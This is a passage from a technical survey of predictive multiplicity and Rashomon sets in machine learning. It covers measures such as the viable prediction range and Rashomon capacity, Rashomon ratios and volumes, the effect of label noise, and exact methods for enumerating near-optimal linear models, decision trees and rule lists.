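Most classifiers compute a probability and then apply a threshold, and counting disagreements after the threshold can exaggerate or hide differences between models. Hsu and Calmon point out that probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a full conflict, although the two models hardly differ.

Logistic regression on the drug data is an extreme case. When it is retrained on large fresh samples, it still gives everybody a probability of about 50%, but which side of 50% a group falls on changes with the sample. Self-consistency would be close to 0.5, near its minimum, even though the probabilities barely change.

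Two models can make the same yes-or-no predictions and still assign very different risks to the same case. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) construct a data set of 400 cases and two models that make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case. The baseline has a log loss of 0.41 and the other model 0.42, and the second is slightly better at ranking the cases by risk. But for one case, the baseline predicts a risk of 9.3% and the other model 40.0%. Both risks are below 50%, so measures based on a 50% threshold show no disagreement. If the case were a loan applicant and the lender refused everyone above 20%, the applicant would be accepted under the baseline and refused under the other model.

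Their remedy is the viable prediction range, the lowest and highest risk that models in the Rashomon set assign to one person:

$$V_\varepsilon(x_i) = \Big[\min_{g \in R(\varepsilon)} g(x_i),\ \max_{g \in R(\varepsilon)} g(x_i)\Big],$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the risk that model $g$ gives. If both models are in the set, the range for that case extends at least from 9.3% to 40.0%. In general there may be gaps inside the range that no good model fills. Logistic regressions within a given tolerance on log loss leave no gaps, because a blend of two models' weights always fits at least as well as the worse of the two.

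To count people, the analyst also has to decide how large a change in risk matters. Calling this $\delta$, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun define (ε, δ)-ambiguity as the share of people whose risk some model in the set would move by at least $\delta$:

$$A_{\delta,\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{g \in R(\varepsilon)} |g(x_i) - g_0(x_i)| \ge \delta\Big].$$

The (ε, δ)-discrepancy is the largest share whose risk a single replacement model would move by that much. The two models above differ by 30.7 points on the case in question, so they are enough to make it count when $\delta$ is 30 points but not when it is 35. (In Frohnapfel and colleagues' δ-ambiguity, by contrast, δ is a share of models.)

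An analyst can compute (ε, δ)-ambiguity from the viable prediction ranges by comparing both ends of each range with the baseline's estimate. This does not work for discrepancy, because one borrower's highest risk estimate may come from a different model than another's. The bound based on error rates no longer helps either, because two models can assign very different risks while making the same classifications.

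The viable prediction range depends entirely on the two most extreme models. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists the standard deviation of the risks across the set as an alternative. If 99 models give a person a 9.3% risk and one gives 40.0%, the range is 30.7 points wide but the standard deviation is only 3.1 points.

### Rashomon capacity

With three or more classes, each model gives a whole list of probabilities for a case, and a single range no longer describes how the lists differ. Hsu and Calmon wanted one number per case that people could read as the number of classes the models are divided between. They required four properties of any such measure:

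1. It lies between 1 and $c$, the number of classes.
2. It equals 1 only if all the models give identical probabilities.
3. It equals $c$ only if, for every class, some model is certain of that class.
4. It never falls when models join the set.

Rashomon capacity meets all four. To calculate it, give each model $m$ a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to 1, and look for the one list of probabilities $q$ that is closest on average to the models' lists $p_m$. Hsu and Calmon measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

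$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{c} p(k)\log_2\frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

which is zero when the two lists are identical. The closest $q$ turns out to be the weighted average of the lists, $\bar{p} = \sum_m w_m p_m$. The average distance from it is

$$\sum_m w_m D_{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar{p}) = H(\bar{p}) - \sum_m w_m H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. This is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models, so it leaves only what comes from their disagreement. Since a Rashomon set has no natural weights, Hsu and Calmon choose the ones that make this quantity as large as possible. They call the largest value $C$, and Rashomon capacity is $2^C$.

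In communications engineering, $C$ is the capacity of a noisy channel. Here, the sender picks a model, and the receiver sees only a class drawn at random with that model's probabilities. $C$ is the most information, in bits, that the receiver can get on average about which model the sender picked. For the borrower to whom every model gives a 50% chance of default, the receiver learns nothing about the model from the class, so $C$ is 0 and the Rashomon capacity is 1. For the borrower to whom half of the models give 0% and the other half 100%, the receiver can tell from the class which half the model came from, so $C$ is 1 bit and the Rashomon capacity is 2.

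If one model gives a probability of 0.2 and another gives 0.8, the best weights are equal by symmetry, so the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so $C$ = 0.278 bits and the capacity is $2^{0.278}$ = 1.21 classes. For probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, $C$ is only 0.0003 bits and the capacity is 1.0002. The capacity therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it would be 2 in both if computed from thresholded predictions. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting both versions.

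Even if the Rashomon set is infinite, at most $c$ models are needed to attain the capacity for a given case. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. Moving two thirds of the middle model's weight to the 0.45 model and one third to the 0.60 model leaves the average prediction unchanged. It lowers the average entropy of the individual predictions, because the entropy curve bulges upwards. The spread therefore grows, so the best weighting puts nothing on the middle model.

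With $c$ classes, the weights must satisfy $c$ linear conditions, of which $c-1$ keep the average list fixed and one makes the weights add up to 1. Minimising the average entropy then takes at most $c$ models with non-zero weight. Hsu and Calmon derive this result from Carathéodory's theorem, which limits how many points one needs to mix to reach any point inside a shape. A program therefore only has to find a few extreme models for each case, though different cases may need different ones.

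In a two-class problem, Rashomon capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range, so it adds no information to the range and is harder to read. The models that give 9.3% and 40.0% have a capacity of only 1.07. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that values can look small and advise that anything above 1.1 may reflect a significant difference, but this case falls below that level.

This is because $C$ grows roughly with the square of the gap between the probabilities, so halving the gap divides $C$ by about four. The same gap also produces a larger $C$ near 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 1% and 11% give about five times as many bits as 45% and 55%, which is reasonable if an elevenfold increase in risk matters more than a small shift near 50%. The range is the better number to report for a loan or a diagnosis with two possible outcomes, while capacity is more useful when there are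 many classes.

### Similar inputs and different reasons

Two models may agree about one person but disagree about someone almost identical. Several measures from 2026 are therefore based on more than the models' predictions for that one person.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) score cases to identify those that a human expert should review. They average the probabilities from several models in the Rashomon set and take the distance of that average from 50%. They then subtract the average amount by which each model's probability changes when the input moves a small distance σ in a random direction. A case is (β, σ)-consistent if its score is at least β. If the average probability is 72% and small changes in the input move a model's probability by five points on average, the score is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17.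 If they move it by 25 points, the score is −0.03.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a case that scores high across the whole Rashomon set very probably also scores high across a small random sample of its models. The proof assumes, among other things, that every model's probability is close to the average. This assumption matters because the score does not directly measure disagreement. Ten models that all give 70%, and do not react to small changes in the input, score 0.2. Seven models that give 100% and three that give 0% also score 0.2, although three in ten would reverse the decision.

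*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) gives each case separate scores for agreement across models and agreement across nearby inputs, and plots them as a pair. This shows when models disagree even if their individual predictions are stable, but users have to decide how to weigh one score against the other.

Models can also reach the same decision for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Drug classifiers A and D both predict recovery for a patient who took only the second drug, but taking that drug counts towards recovery in A and against it in D. For pairs of models that predict the same class, the paper compares which features contributed most to each prediction. It treats low overlap as evidence of different reasons but not proof, because methods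 for scoring features may not reflect how a model works.

### What each measure answers

Ganesh and colleagues record whether each measure in their review changes in only one direction as the Rashomon set grows. If a measure can only increase, calculating it on a sample of models from the set gives a lower bound, but such a measure is also the most vulnerable to error if a model is wrongly included. The last column of the table assumes the baseline stays the same.

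| Measure | Question it answers | Worst case or average over models | Can only grow as the set grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What share of people would some good model treat differently? | Worst case for each person | Yes |
| Discrepancy | What is the largest share of predictions that one replacement model could change? | Worst case for the whole data set | Yes |
| Pairwise disagreement | How often do two random models differ about this person? | Average | No |
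| Self-consistency | How often do two models from the same training process agree about this person? | Average | No |
| Conflict ratio (2026) | What share of models is in the minority about this person? | Average | No |
| δ-ambiguity (2026) | For what share of people is that minority larger than δ? | Average | Only when δ is 0 |
| Obscurity | What share of the other models disagrees with the best one? | Average | No |
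| Churn | What share of predictions did this update change? | Neither, as it compares two given models | Does not apply |
| Viable prediction range | What are the lowest and highest risks that good models give this person? | Worst case | Yes |
| (ε, δ)-ambiguity and discrepancy | The same as ambiguity and discrepancy, but for changes in risk of at least δ | Worst case | Yes |
| Rashomon capacity | Between how many classes are the models effectively divided about this person? | Worst case | Yes |
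| (β, σ)-consistency (2026) | Is the average prediction far from 50%, and do the models react little to small changes in the input? | Average | No |

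## Measuring how many near-equal models there are

Measures of disagreement do not show how large a Rashomon set is. Ambiguity on the drug data is 100% with only four patterns of predictions, and it would stay at 100% if there were many more. Semenova, Rudin and Parr introduced the Rashomon ratio in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) to measure size. The ratio is the share of a hypothesis class that lies in the Rashomon set, so they can use it to compare classes of very different sizes.

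### Counts, volumes and patterns

For a finite class, the Rashomon ratio is a matter of counting:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|R(\varepsilon)|}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

Suppose an analyst of the drug data allows only linear classifiers with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 models. Four of them classify 75 patients correctly and none does better, so with a tolerance of zero the ratio is 4/36, or 11%.

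If the weights and threshold can take any value, there are infinitely many models, so the ratio has to use volumes instead of counts. The analyst picks a region of parameter values and a prior, which is a probability distribution over that region. The ratio is the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior belongs to the Rashomon set. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and thresholds between −2 and 2, the ratio is 1/12, or 8.3%.

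The pattern Rashomon ratio counts distinct lists of predictions on the data instead of models. There are 16 ways to label the four groups of patients, and linear classifiers can produce 14 of them, all except the correct labelling and its opposite. Four of the 14 tie for best, so the pattern ratio is 4/14, or 29%. This is higher than the ratio among the 36 models because 24 of those models each give every patient the same prediction, and together they count as only two patterns. Raising the tolerance to 25 percentage points increases the pattern ratio to 10/14.

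| What the analyst measures on the drug data | Share that ties for best |
|---|---|
| 36 classifiers with whole-number weights | 11% |
| Volume, thresholds from −2 to 2 | 8.3% |
| Volume, thresholds from −20 to 20 | 0.8% |
| Patterns of predictions | 29% |

Counting patterns has problems of its own. Hsu and Calmon point out that the cost of computing the pattern ratio grows exponentially with the number of cases. It also becomes uninformative for very flexible classes. If a class can produce every possible labelling of $n$ cases, it contains a perfect model, and the good patterns are simply those with at most $\varepsilon n$ mistakes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr show that the pattern ratio therefore approaches

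$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i \le \varepsilon n}\binom{n}{i},$$

which depends only on the tolerance and the number of cases. With a tolerance of 1%, 100 cases give 101 good patterns and 1,000 cases give about 2.7 × 10²³. The ratio meanwhile falls from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻²⁷⁸. A neural network large enough to fit any labels would have the same ratio on real records as on records with random labels.

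### Why volume depends so strongly on the tolerance

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss often looks like a bowl. Let $u_1, \dots, u_p$ be the distances from the best parameters along the bowl's $p$ axes, and let $\lambda_i$ measure how steeply the loss rises along axis $i$. Then

$$L = L_{\min} + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i u_i^2.$$

A model belongs to the Rashomon set if the sum is at most $\varepsilon$. Moving along axis $i$ alone, one can go a distance of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$ before leaving the set. The set is therefore an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with these distances as its half-widths. Its volume is the volume of a ball of radius 1 times the product of the half-widths:

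$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{\pi^{p/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^{p/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_p}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

With two parameters, where $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and the tolerance is 0.01, the half-widths are 0.1 and 1, and the area is 0.31. Halving the tolerance shrinks each half-width by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which halves the area. With 1,000 parameters, the same change divides the volume by $2^{500}$, or about 10¹⁵⁰, so the volume of a Rashomon set with many parameters means little without the exact tolerance.

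By the same formula, lowering the tolerance by 1% multiplies the volume by $0.99^{p/2}$. With 1,000 parameters, that shrinks the set to 0.7% of its original volume. More than 99% of the volume therefore belongs to models that are nearly as bad as the tolerance allows, so a model drawn uniformly at random from the set is a poor stand-in for one that training would produce.

For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty $C$ on the squared size of the weights, the loss is exactly a quadratic bowl. Semenova, Rudin and Parr derive the Rashomon set's volume with $\lambda_i = s_i^2 + C$, where $s_i^2$ measures how much the features vary along axis $i$. The formula does not include the outcomes, so replacing every outcome with a random number would not change the volume for the same tolerance and penalty. Their paper describes ridge regression as unusual in this respect.

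### What volume leaves out

Volume also depends on how the analyst parameterizes the models. Suppose each model gives every patient the same chance $p$ of recovery, and models with $p$ between 45% and 55% are good enough. If the prior spreads $p$ evenly from 0 to 1, the ratio is 10%. If the prior instead spreads the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, evenly from −10 to 10, it covers almost exactly the same models, but the good ones lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ratio is 2%.

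The ratio depends as much on the region as on the parameters. On the drug data, every classifier with a threshold beyond ±2 gives everyone the same prediction. Widening the range of thresholds from ±2 to ±20 adds only bad models, but it divides the ratio by ten.

Volume can also count the same function many times. If a model includes age in both years and days, the two weights can change together without changing any prediction. Without a penalty on the weights, the set extends forever in that direction and has infinite volume. Semenova, Rudin and Parr recommend choosing parameters so that nearby values give similar functions, or counting patterns instead. Neural networks have many such flat directions, so the rule that volume grows as $\varepsilon^{p/2}$ generally does not hold for them.

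### A large set can agree and a small one can conflict

Suppose a hospital flags patients whose blood reading is above a cut-off, and none of its patients has a reading between 5 and 6. A million cut-offs between 5 and 6 give a million models that all flag the same patients. By contrast, any two of the four drug classifiers disagree on half of the patients.

Biologists use algorithms to predict which type of cell each immature cell will become. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) compared such models on stem-cell data and found that the amount of disagreement depended on which models were included. With 24 versions of one algorithm, predictions conflicted for 3.8% of cells. The figure rose to 17.3% when the 24 versions came from two algorithms. Among sets of only eight models, it ranged from 0.7% to 20.3%.

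Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, combine size and disagreement into a measure called pattern diversity. It is pairwise disagreement averaged over all cases, with two changes. Each pattern of predictions counts once, however many models produce it, and each pattern is also paired with itself. Including those self-pairs lowers the figure for the drug data from 50% to 37.5%. Adding a million more classifiers that make the same predictions as A would not change the figure.

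### Large sets and simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr focused on whether an accurate complex model has an equally accurate simple alternative, rather than on conflict between models. They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random selection of the complex ones. If a share $r$ of the complex models is in the Rashomon set, the probability that $k$ randomly selected models are all outside it is about $(1-r)^k$. For $r$ = 1% and $k$ = 500, that is about 0.7%.

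If the simple class contains a good model, its best member will probably do well on the training data. With 10,000 records, there is a 99% chance that that member's training error exceeds the true error of the best complex model by no more than the tolerance plus 1.5 percentage points. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (Coupkova and Boutin, 2024) extends this reasoning to infinite classes and shows that when the Rashomon ratio is large, an analyst can pick the best of a random subset of models without raising the training loss much. Choosing from fewer models also makes overfitting less likely.

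Simple model classes are not random selections in practice, so the 2019 paper gives a second argument, which makes precise the one Rudin used against the Occam dilemma. Suppose every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, measured by how much their predictions differ. Suppose also that models with similar predictions have similar losses. If several balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model. For example, if the Rashomon set is a line segment of length 1 and δ = 0.1, each ball is a stretch of length 0.2. Five of them fit, so the set contains at least five simple models. Rudin and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for tabular data.

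The result depends largely on that assumption. If even the best complex model has a close simple neighbour, and similar predictions mean similar losses, then a simple model that is nearly as accurate exists whatever the size of the set. A larger set guarantees more simple models to choose from, but size here has to mean width rather than volume, because a long, thin set can have a large volume without having room for a single ball of radius δ.

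Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested the idea on 38 public classification data sets. For each, they estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They also trained five kinds of model on each data set, from logistic regression to random forests. Wherever the ratio was large, all five had training accuracies within about five points of one another and did about as well on new data as on the training data.

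A "large" ratio here was about 10⁻³⁹, and a small one was 10⁻⁴² or less. Even at the large ratio, a random selection would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to have a good chance of including one from the set, so the first argument cannot explain the result. Parikh describes the same line of research as finding ratios above 10%, about 38 orders of magnitude higher than the figures in the 2019 paper.

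On some data sets, however, the five methods performed alike even though the ratio was small. The authors suggest that correlated features or too broad a class of models may have made those ratios look smaller than they should. If so, a small ratio is a weak guide, and an analyst may learn as much by running several methods and comparing their scores, which also takes far less computation.

They found a more regular pattern when they made the model class steadily more complex, for instance by allowing deeper trees. At first the best model's error fell while the ratio stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped steeply. All 52 data sets they tried, including 14 for regression, showed at least part of this curve. They propose choosing the class at the bend in the curve, where added complexity stops improving the fit and mostly adds bad models.

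### How noise enlarges the set

Rudin's argument that noise makes a larger share of models look equally good comes from the 2023 paper, which works it out step by step. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\rho$, independently of everything else. A model with error rate $e$ on the correct labels then has an expected error rate of

$$e' = e(1-2\rho) + \rho.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, an error rate of 10% becomes 18%. The variance of the loss on a single case, which is $e'(1-e')$ for an error rate $e'$, rises from 0.09 to 0.15, which makes overfitting easier.

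Semenova, Chen and colleagues simulated how an analyst would respond to the overfitting. They added noise to four data sets and used held-back records to choose the depth of a tree. The best depth fell as the noise rose. Simpler model classes had larger Rashomon ratios, both for trees of depth one to seven and for linear models with one to four variables. The researchers also prove that the ratio is larger for shallower trees if two main conditions hold. Each end point of every good tree must have clearly more correct predictions than wrong ones, and there must be enough features that are useless by themselves.

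In this account, the ratio grows because the analyst has changed the class. The paper's result for ridge regression shows how much depends on that. Adding random noise to the features has the same effect as raising the penalty $C$. The authors exclude weights so large that the penalty alone would exceed a fixed maximum loss $L_{\max}$, which leaves a ball of radius $\sqrt{L_{\max}/C}$ as the hypothesis class. Dividing the volume of the ellipsoid by that of the ball gives

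$$\text{ratio} = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}}\right)^{p/2}\prod_{i=1}^{p}\sqrt{\frac{C}{s_i^2+C}},$$

which rises with $C$. But the ellipsoid itself gets smaller. With one feature and $s^2 = 4$, raising $C$ from 1 to 4 increases the ratio by 58% while the Rashomon set shrinks by 21%. The ratio rises only because the class shrinks faster, by 50%.

Label noise can also enlarge the set when the model class stays the same. By the formula for $e'$, noise multiplies the expected difference between two models' error rates by $1-2\rho$. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that was two points worse than the best is now only one point worse, so it falls within a tolerance of one point. This was tested on 12 data sets by flipping up to 25% of the labels and listing every good tree of depth four or less. On average, the number of good trees and the number of patterns both rose with the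 noise. Pattern diversity rose on most of the data sets but stayed about the same on two. One of these was the FICO loan data, which were probably very noisy to begin with.

The theoretical evidence on diversity is weaker than the experimental evidence. The paper proves only that noise raises an upper bound on diversity, so diversity itself might not increase. It acknowledges that it has no lower bound and that its results may not hold for other losses. For example, if a loss penalizes large errors very heavily, one mislabelled outlier could determine which models belong to the set.

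### Why finite data always leave ties

A finite sample cannot rank all models, even if every label is correct, and *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) treats the effect as unavoidable for this reason. Suppose two models make different predictions for 10% of cases and an analyst compares them on 1,000 records. The difference between their measured error rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or one percentage point, so the analyst cannot reliably detect a true difference of less than about two points. With 100,000 records, the limit is about 0.2 points, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take nearly 400,000 records.

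More data lower the smallest difference in error that an analyst can detect, but never to zero. When parameters can vary continuously, small changes to the best model usually change its true error by less than this limit. Some ties therefore always remain, although the tied models may differ on very few cases.

### When multiplicity widens a prediction interval

Someone who predicts a number, such as a house price, often reports an interval that should contain the true value, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a common way to set its width, using the errors that one model makes on held-back records. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, ask how much wider the interval must be to cover the predictions of every model in the Rashomon set. For ridge regression with normally distributed features, they prove that the answer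 changes sharply around a critical tolerance

$$\varepsilon^\star = \Theta\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, $p$ the number of features, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Below this tolerance, the new intervals are about as wide as ordinary conformal ones. Above it, differences between models account for most of the width.

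The ellipsoid gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the loss is the average squared error, and the penalty is negligible. Changing the weights by a vector $u$ then raises the loss by $\|u\|^2$, so the Rashomon set is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a house with features $x$, the prediction changes by $u \cdot x$, which is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|x\|$. Since $\|x\|$ is about $\sqrt{p}$, the largest change is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon p}$, which matches the noise $\sigma$ when $\varepsilon = \sigma^2/p$.

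With 100 features and $\sigma = 1$, this happens at a tolerance of 0.01, which is 1% of the noise variance. At that tolerance, some good model changes the prediction for this house by about 1 but the prediction for a typical other house by only about 0.1. Each house has a different good model that changes its prediction the most, much as ambiguity can be high while discrepancy is low.

On six public data sets, Nguyen and colleagues found that standard tolerances were always below the critical one, and they conclude that multiplicity is invisible in the prediction intervals of typical tabular regression. The proof covers one kind of model with one distribution of features, and six data sets are few. The result also concerns the width of intervals, not yes-or-no decisions. A change in a prediction much smaller than the noise would hardly widen an interval, but it could still move an applicant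 across a lender's cut-off.

The extreme models are also very hard to find by chance. In a 100-dimensional ball, the models that change a given prediction by at least half the maximum take up less than a millionth of the volume. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their intervals cannot be approximated by sampling when the extreme models occupy such a small region. Computing the intervals exactly is feasible when the model class and loss are convex, as in ridge regression, but NP-hard for combinations of trees, which means no known method is fast in every case.

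## Finding the models in a Rashomon set

Ambiguity and discrepancy depend on the most unusual models in a Rashomon set, which random sampling rarely finds. For linear classifiers, small decision trees and a few other simple classes, researchers can find these models with an exact search or even list the whole set. For neural networks, they can only use the good models they manage to collect.

### Integer programs for linear classifiers

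To compute discrepancy, Marx and colleagues search directly for the linear classifier that disagrees most with the baseline. They write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline about person $i$ and 0 if it disagrees. The program looks for the weights that make the sum of the $a_i$ as small as possible, subject to

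$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,h_0(x_i)\,(1-a_i) \le \varepsilon,$$

where outcomes and predictions are +1 or −1. The product $y_i h_0(x_i)$ is +1 where the baseline is right and −1 where it is wrong. Reversing a correct prediction therefore adds an error, reversing a wrong one removes an error, and the net increase must stay within the tolerance. On the drug data, switching from classifier A to B reverses 25 correct predictions and 25 wrong ones. The net increase is zero, so B qualifies even with no tolerance.

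Computing ambiguity requires solving a separate optimization program for each person, which finds the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. The person counts towards ambiguity if this classifier's error rate is within the tolerance; otherwise, no linear classifier within the tolerance reverses the prediction. The same error rates give the ambiguity at every tolerance, whereas the discrepancy program has to be solved again for each one.

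Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They fix some of the whole-number unknowns, work out the best result that could still follow, and drop that branch if they have already found a solution at least as good. A solver that runs out of time still returns the best classifier it has found and a limit on how much better any other could be, which together bracket the true value. Marx and colleagues allowed six hours for all the ambiguity programs on a data set. For a data set of 5,380 people, with 80% used for training, that is about five seconds per person in the training data.

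### Listing every good tree and rule list

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, which lists every tree in the Rashomon set instead of finding one extreme model at a time. It cannot check all possible trees one by one, because even ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less. It scores each tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf (end point). A tree belongs to the set if its score is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the best score, so the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a proportion of the best score.

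Suppose there are 1,000 records, the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree makes 200 errors with five leaves, for a score of 0.25. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 0.275. TreeFARMS builds trees from the top down, so at each stage some leaves are final and others may still split. If a four-leaf tree already makes 240 errors in its final leaves, its score will be at least 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28, even if its other leaves make no errors. That is over the limit, so the program can discard this tree and every tree that could grow from it.

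The program can discard more trees by using records with identical features but different outcomes, since any tree must get some of them wrong. If the final leaves contain only 220 errors, the lowest possible score seems to be 0.26. But if the unfinished leaves contain 20 of these unavoidable errors, the lowest possible score rises to 0.28 and the program discards this tree too. With ten unavoidable errors, it is 0.27, so the tree itself could still qualify, but no larger tree grown from it could, because one more leaf adds 0.01.

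A program that searches for only the best tree can discard anything worse than the best one found so far. TreeFARMS first finds the best tree, then searches again with the limit for discarding trees fixed at 0.275. It saves memory by storing subtrees instead of whole trees. If 1,000 good subtrees fit on the left of a split and 1,000 on the right, they can form up to a million trees, but the program stores only 2,000 subtrees.

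On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. It took about three seconds on the COMPAS data, records of American defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. With a smaller leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, the Rashomon set for COMPAS contained 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory, though the program can still draw trees from the set at random. These figures count trees, many of which may make the same predictions.

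Xin and colleagues compared the full list with the trees found by more common methods. In 46 seconds on Monk2, a program that samples trees at random from a Bayesian model found 488 distinct trees. Random forests and other methods that fit trees to parts of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not good enough to belong to the set.

Researchers can use the same list to answer further questions without another search. For example, Xin and colleagues prove that if the best score is 0.25 and the tolerance is at least 8%, then whichever 1% of the records is deleted, the list contains the best tree for the remaining records.

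*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) enumerates models of a different class, rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. One list for the COMPAS data, which is 60.9% accurate, predicts reoffending for men with juvenile crimes, then for anyone aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences, and for nobody else. The paper's program, CorelsEnum, extends lists one rule at a time. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not catch, so they cannot correct earlier errors, and the program can discard any list that already has too many.

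With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, CorelsEnum found all 23,354 good lists of up to three rules in about 1,000 seconds. An earlier method, which repeatedly reran an optimiser with some conditions removed, had found only 40 by its 6,000-second time limit. Searching longer lists soon takes much more computation, because with 100 conditions to choose from, allowing a fourth rule multiplies the number of possible lists by 200.

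Rudin and colleagues call TreeFARMS the first algorithm to find all good models in a nontrivial class, although Mata and colleagues had enumerated rule lists a few months earlier. Rudin and colleagues also describe programs for scoring systems and for sparse additive models, which add up a separate score for each of a few features. Each program takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size, much longer than finding a single model. No program can list all the good additive models, because their scores can take any value. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) explains that the method for these models approximates the set by an ellipsoid, the exact shape of the Rashomon set for ridge regression.

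A newer approach by Arslan and colleagues (2026) lists sparse trees in order of score, starting with the best, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. An analyst who stops the search early still has the complete Rashomon set for a smaller tolerance.

### What 1,100 models missed

Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, as an analyst without special tools might, varying only the strength of two penalties on the weights. With a tolerance of one percentage point, these models gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the integer programs.

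The 1,100 models varied little because the analyst adjusted only two penalties, while a linear classifier on these data has 19 adjustable numbers, one for each of 18 features and a constant. Each model also minimised a penalised log loss, although the Rashomon set depends on the error rate. The two analyses used different baselines, which may explain part of the gap. More varied samples can come much closer to the exact figure, as Frohnapfel and colleagues' 500 decision trees did.

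A sample from the Rashomon set gives only a lower bound on worst-case measures such as ambiguity, because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. Finding one conflicting model proves that a conflict exists, but a sample can miss such models. If 1 in 1,000 models in the set reverses a person's prediction, a random sample of 100 will include none of these models about 90% of the time.

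The estimate is a lower bound only if every model in the sample belongs to the Rashomon set. Researchers who cannot find the best model in a class usually measure the tolerance from the best model in their sample. If that model performs too far below the best in the class, models outside the set are counted as members, and the measured ambiguity could be too high.

Exact search builds each alternative model to change one person's prediction, so it can find models that ordinary training might never produce. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the baseline predicted rearrest. The search found another classifier with the same error rates, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, that predicted no rearrest and changed hardly any other prediction. Marx and colleagues call such models "pathological" classifiers. The exact ambiguity of 44% therefore correctly measures the share of people whom some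 equally accurate linear model would treat differently, but it may greatly overstate how many would get a new prediction if a developer retrained the model a few times.

### Retraining under a constraint

For models that predict risks, Watson-Daniels and colleagues estimate each person's viable prediction range by retraining with target risks of 1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and 99%. For each target above the person's baseline risk, they train the best logistic regression that gives this person at least the target risk. For each target below the baseline, they train the best one that gives at most the target risk. A target lies within the range if the resulting model is within the tolerance.

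Suppose a borrower has a baseline risk of 9.3%, and the retrained model is good enough at a target of 40% but not at 50%. The top of the borrower's range is then between 40% and 50%, but the method gives 40%. A coarse set of targets therefore makes the range too narrow. To find out exactly whether some good model changes the risk by at least δ, the analyst has to include the baseline risk plus and minus δ among the targets.

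The method can be exact because the log loss of logistic regression has no misleading local minima. The condition on the person's risk does not create any, since requiring a risk of at least $p$ only means requiring

$$w \cdot x_i \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is linear in the weights $w$. Each retraining therefore finds the best model that meets the condition. The cost comes from the number of retrainings. With 11 targets and 5,000 people there are up to 55,000, although each can start from the previous solution.

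If the analyst instead calls models near-equal when they rank people by risk about equally well, the method gives only a lower bound on ambiguity, because the retraining still minimises log loss. Discrepancy again needs a mixed-integer program, because it depends on a single model's predictions for everyone. The limit on the loss is now a curved constraint, so the solver approximates it with linear ones and adds another whenever a solution breaks the true limit.

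### Collecting good neural networks

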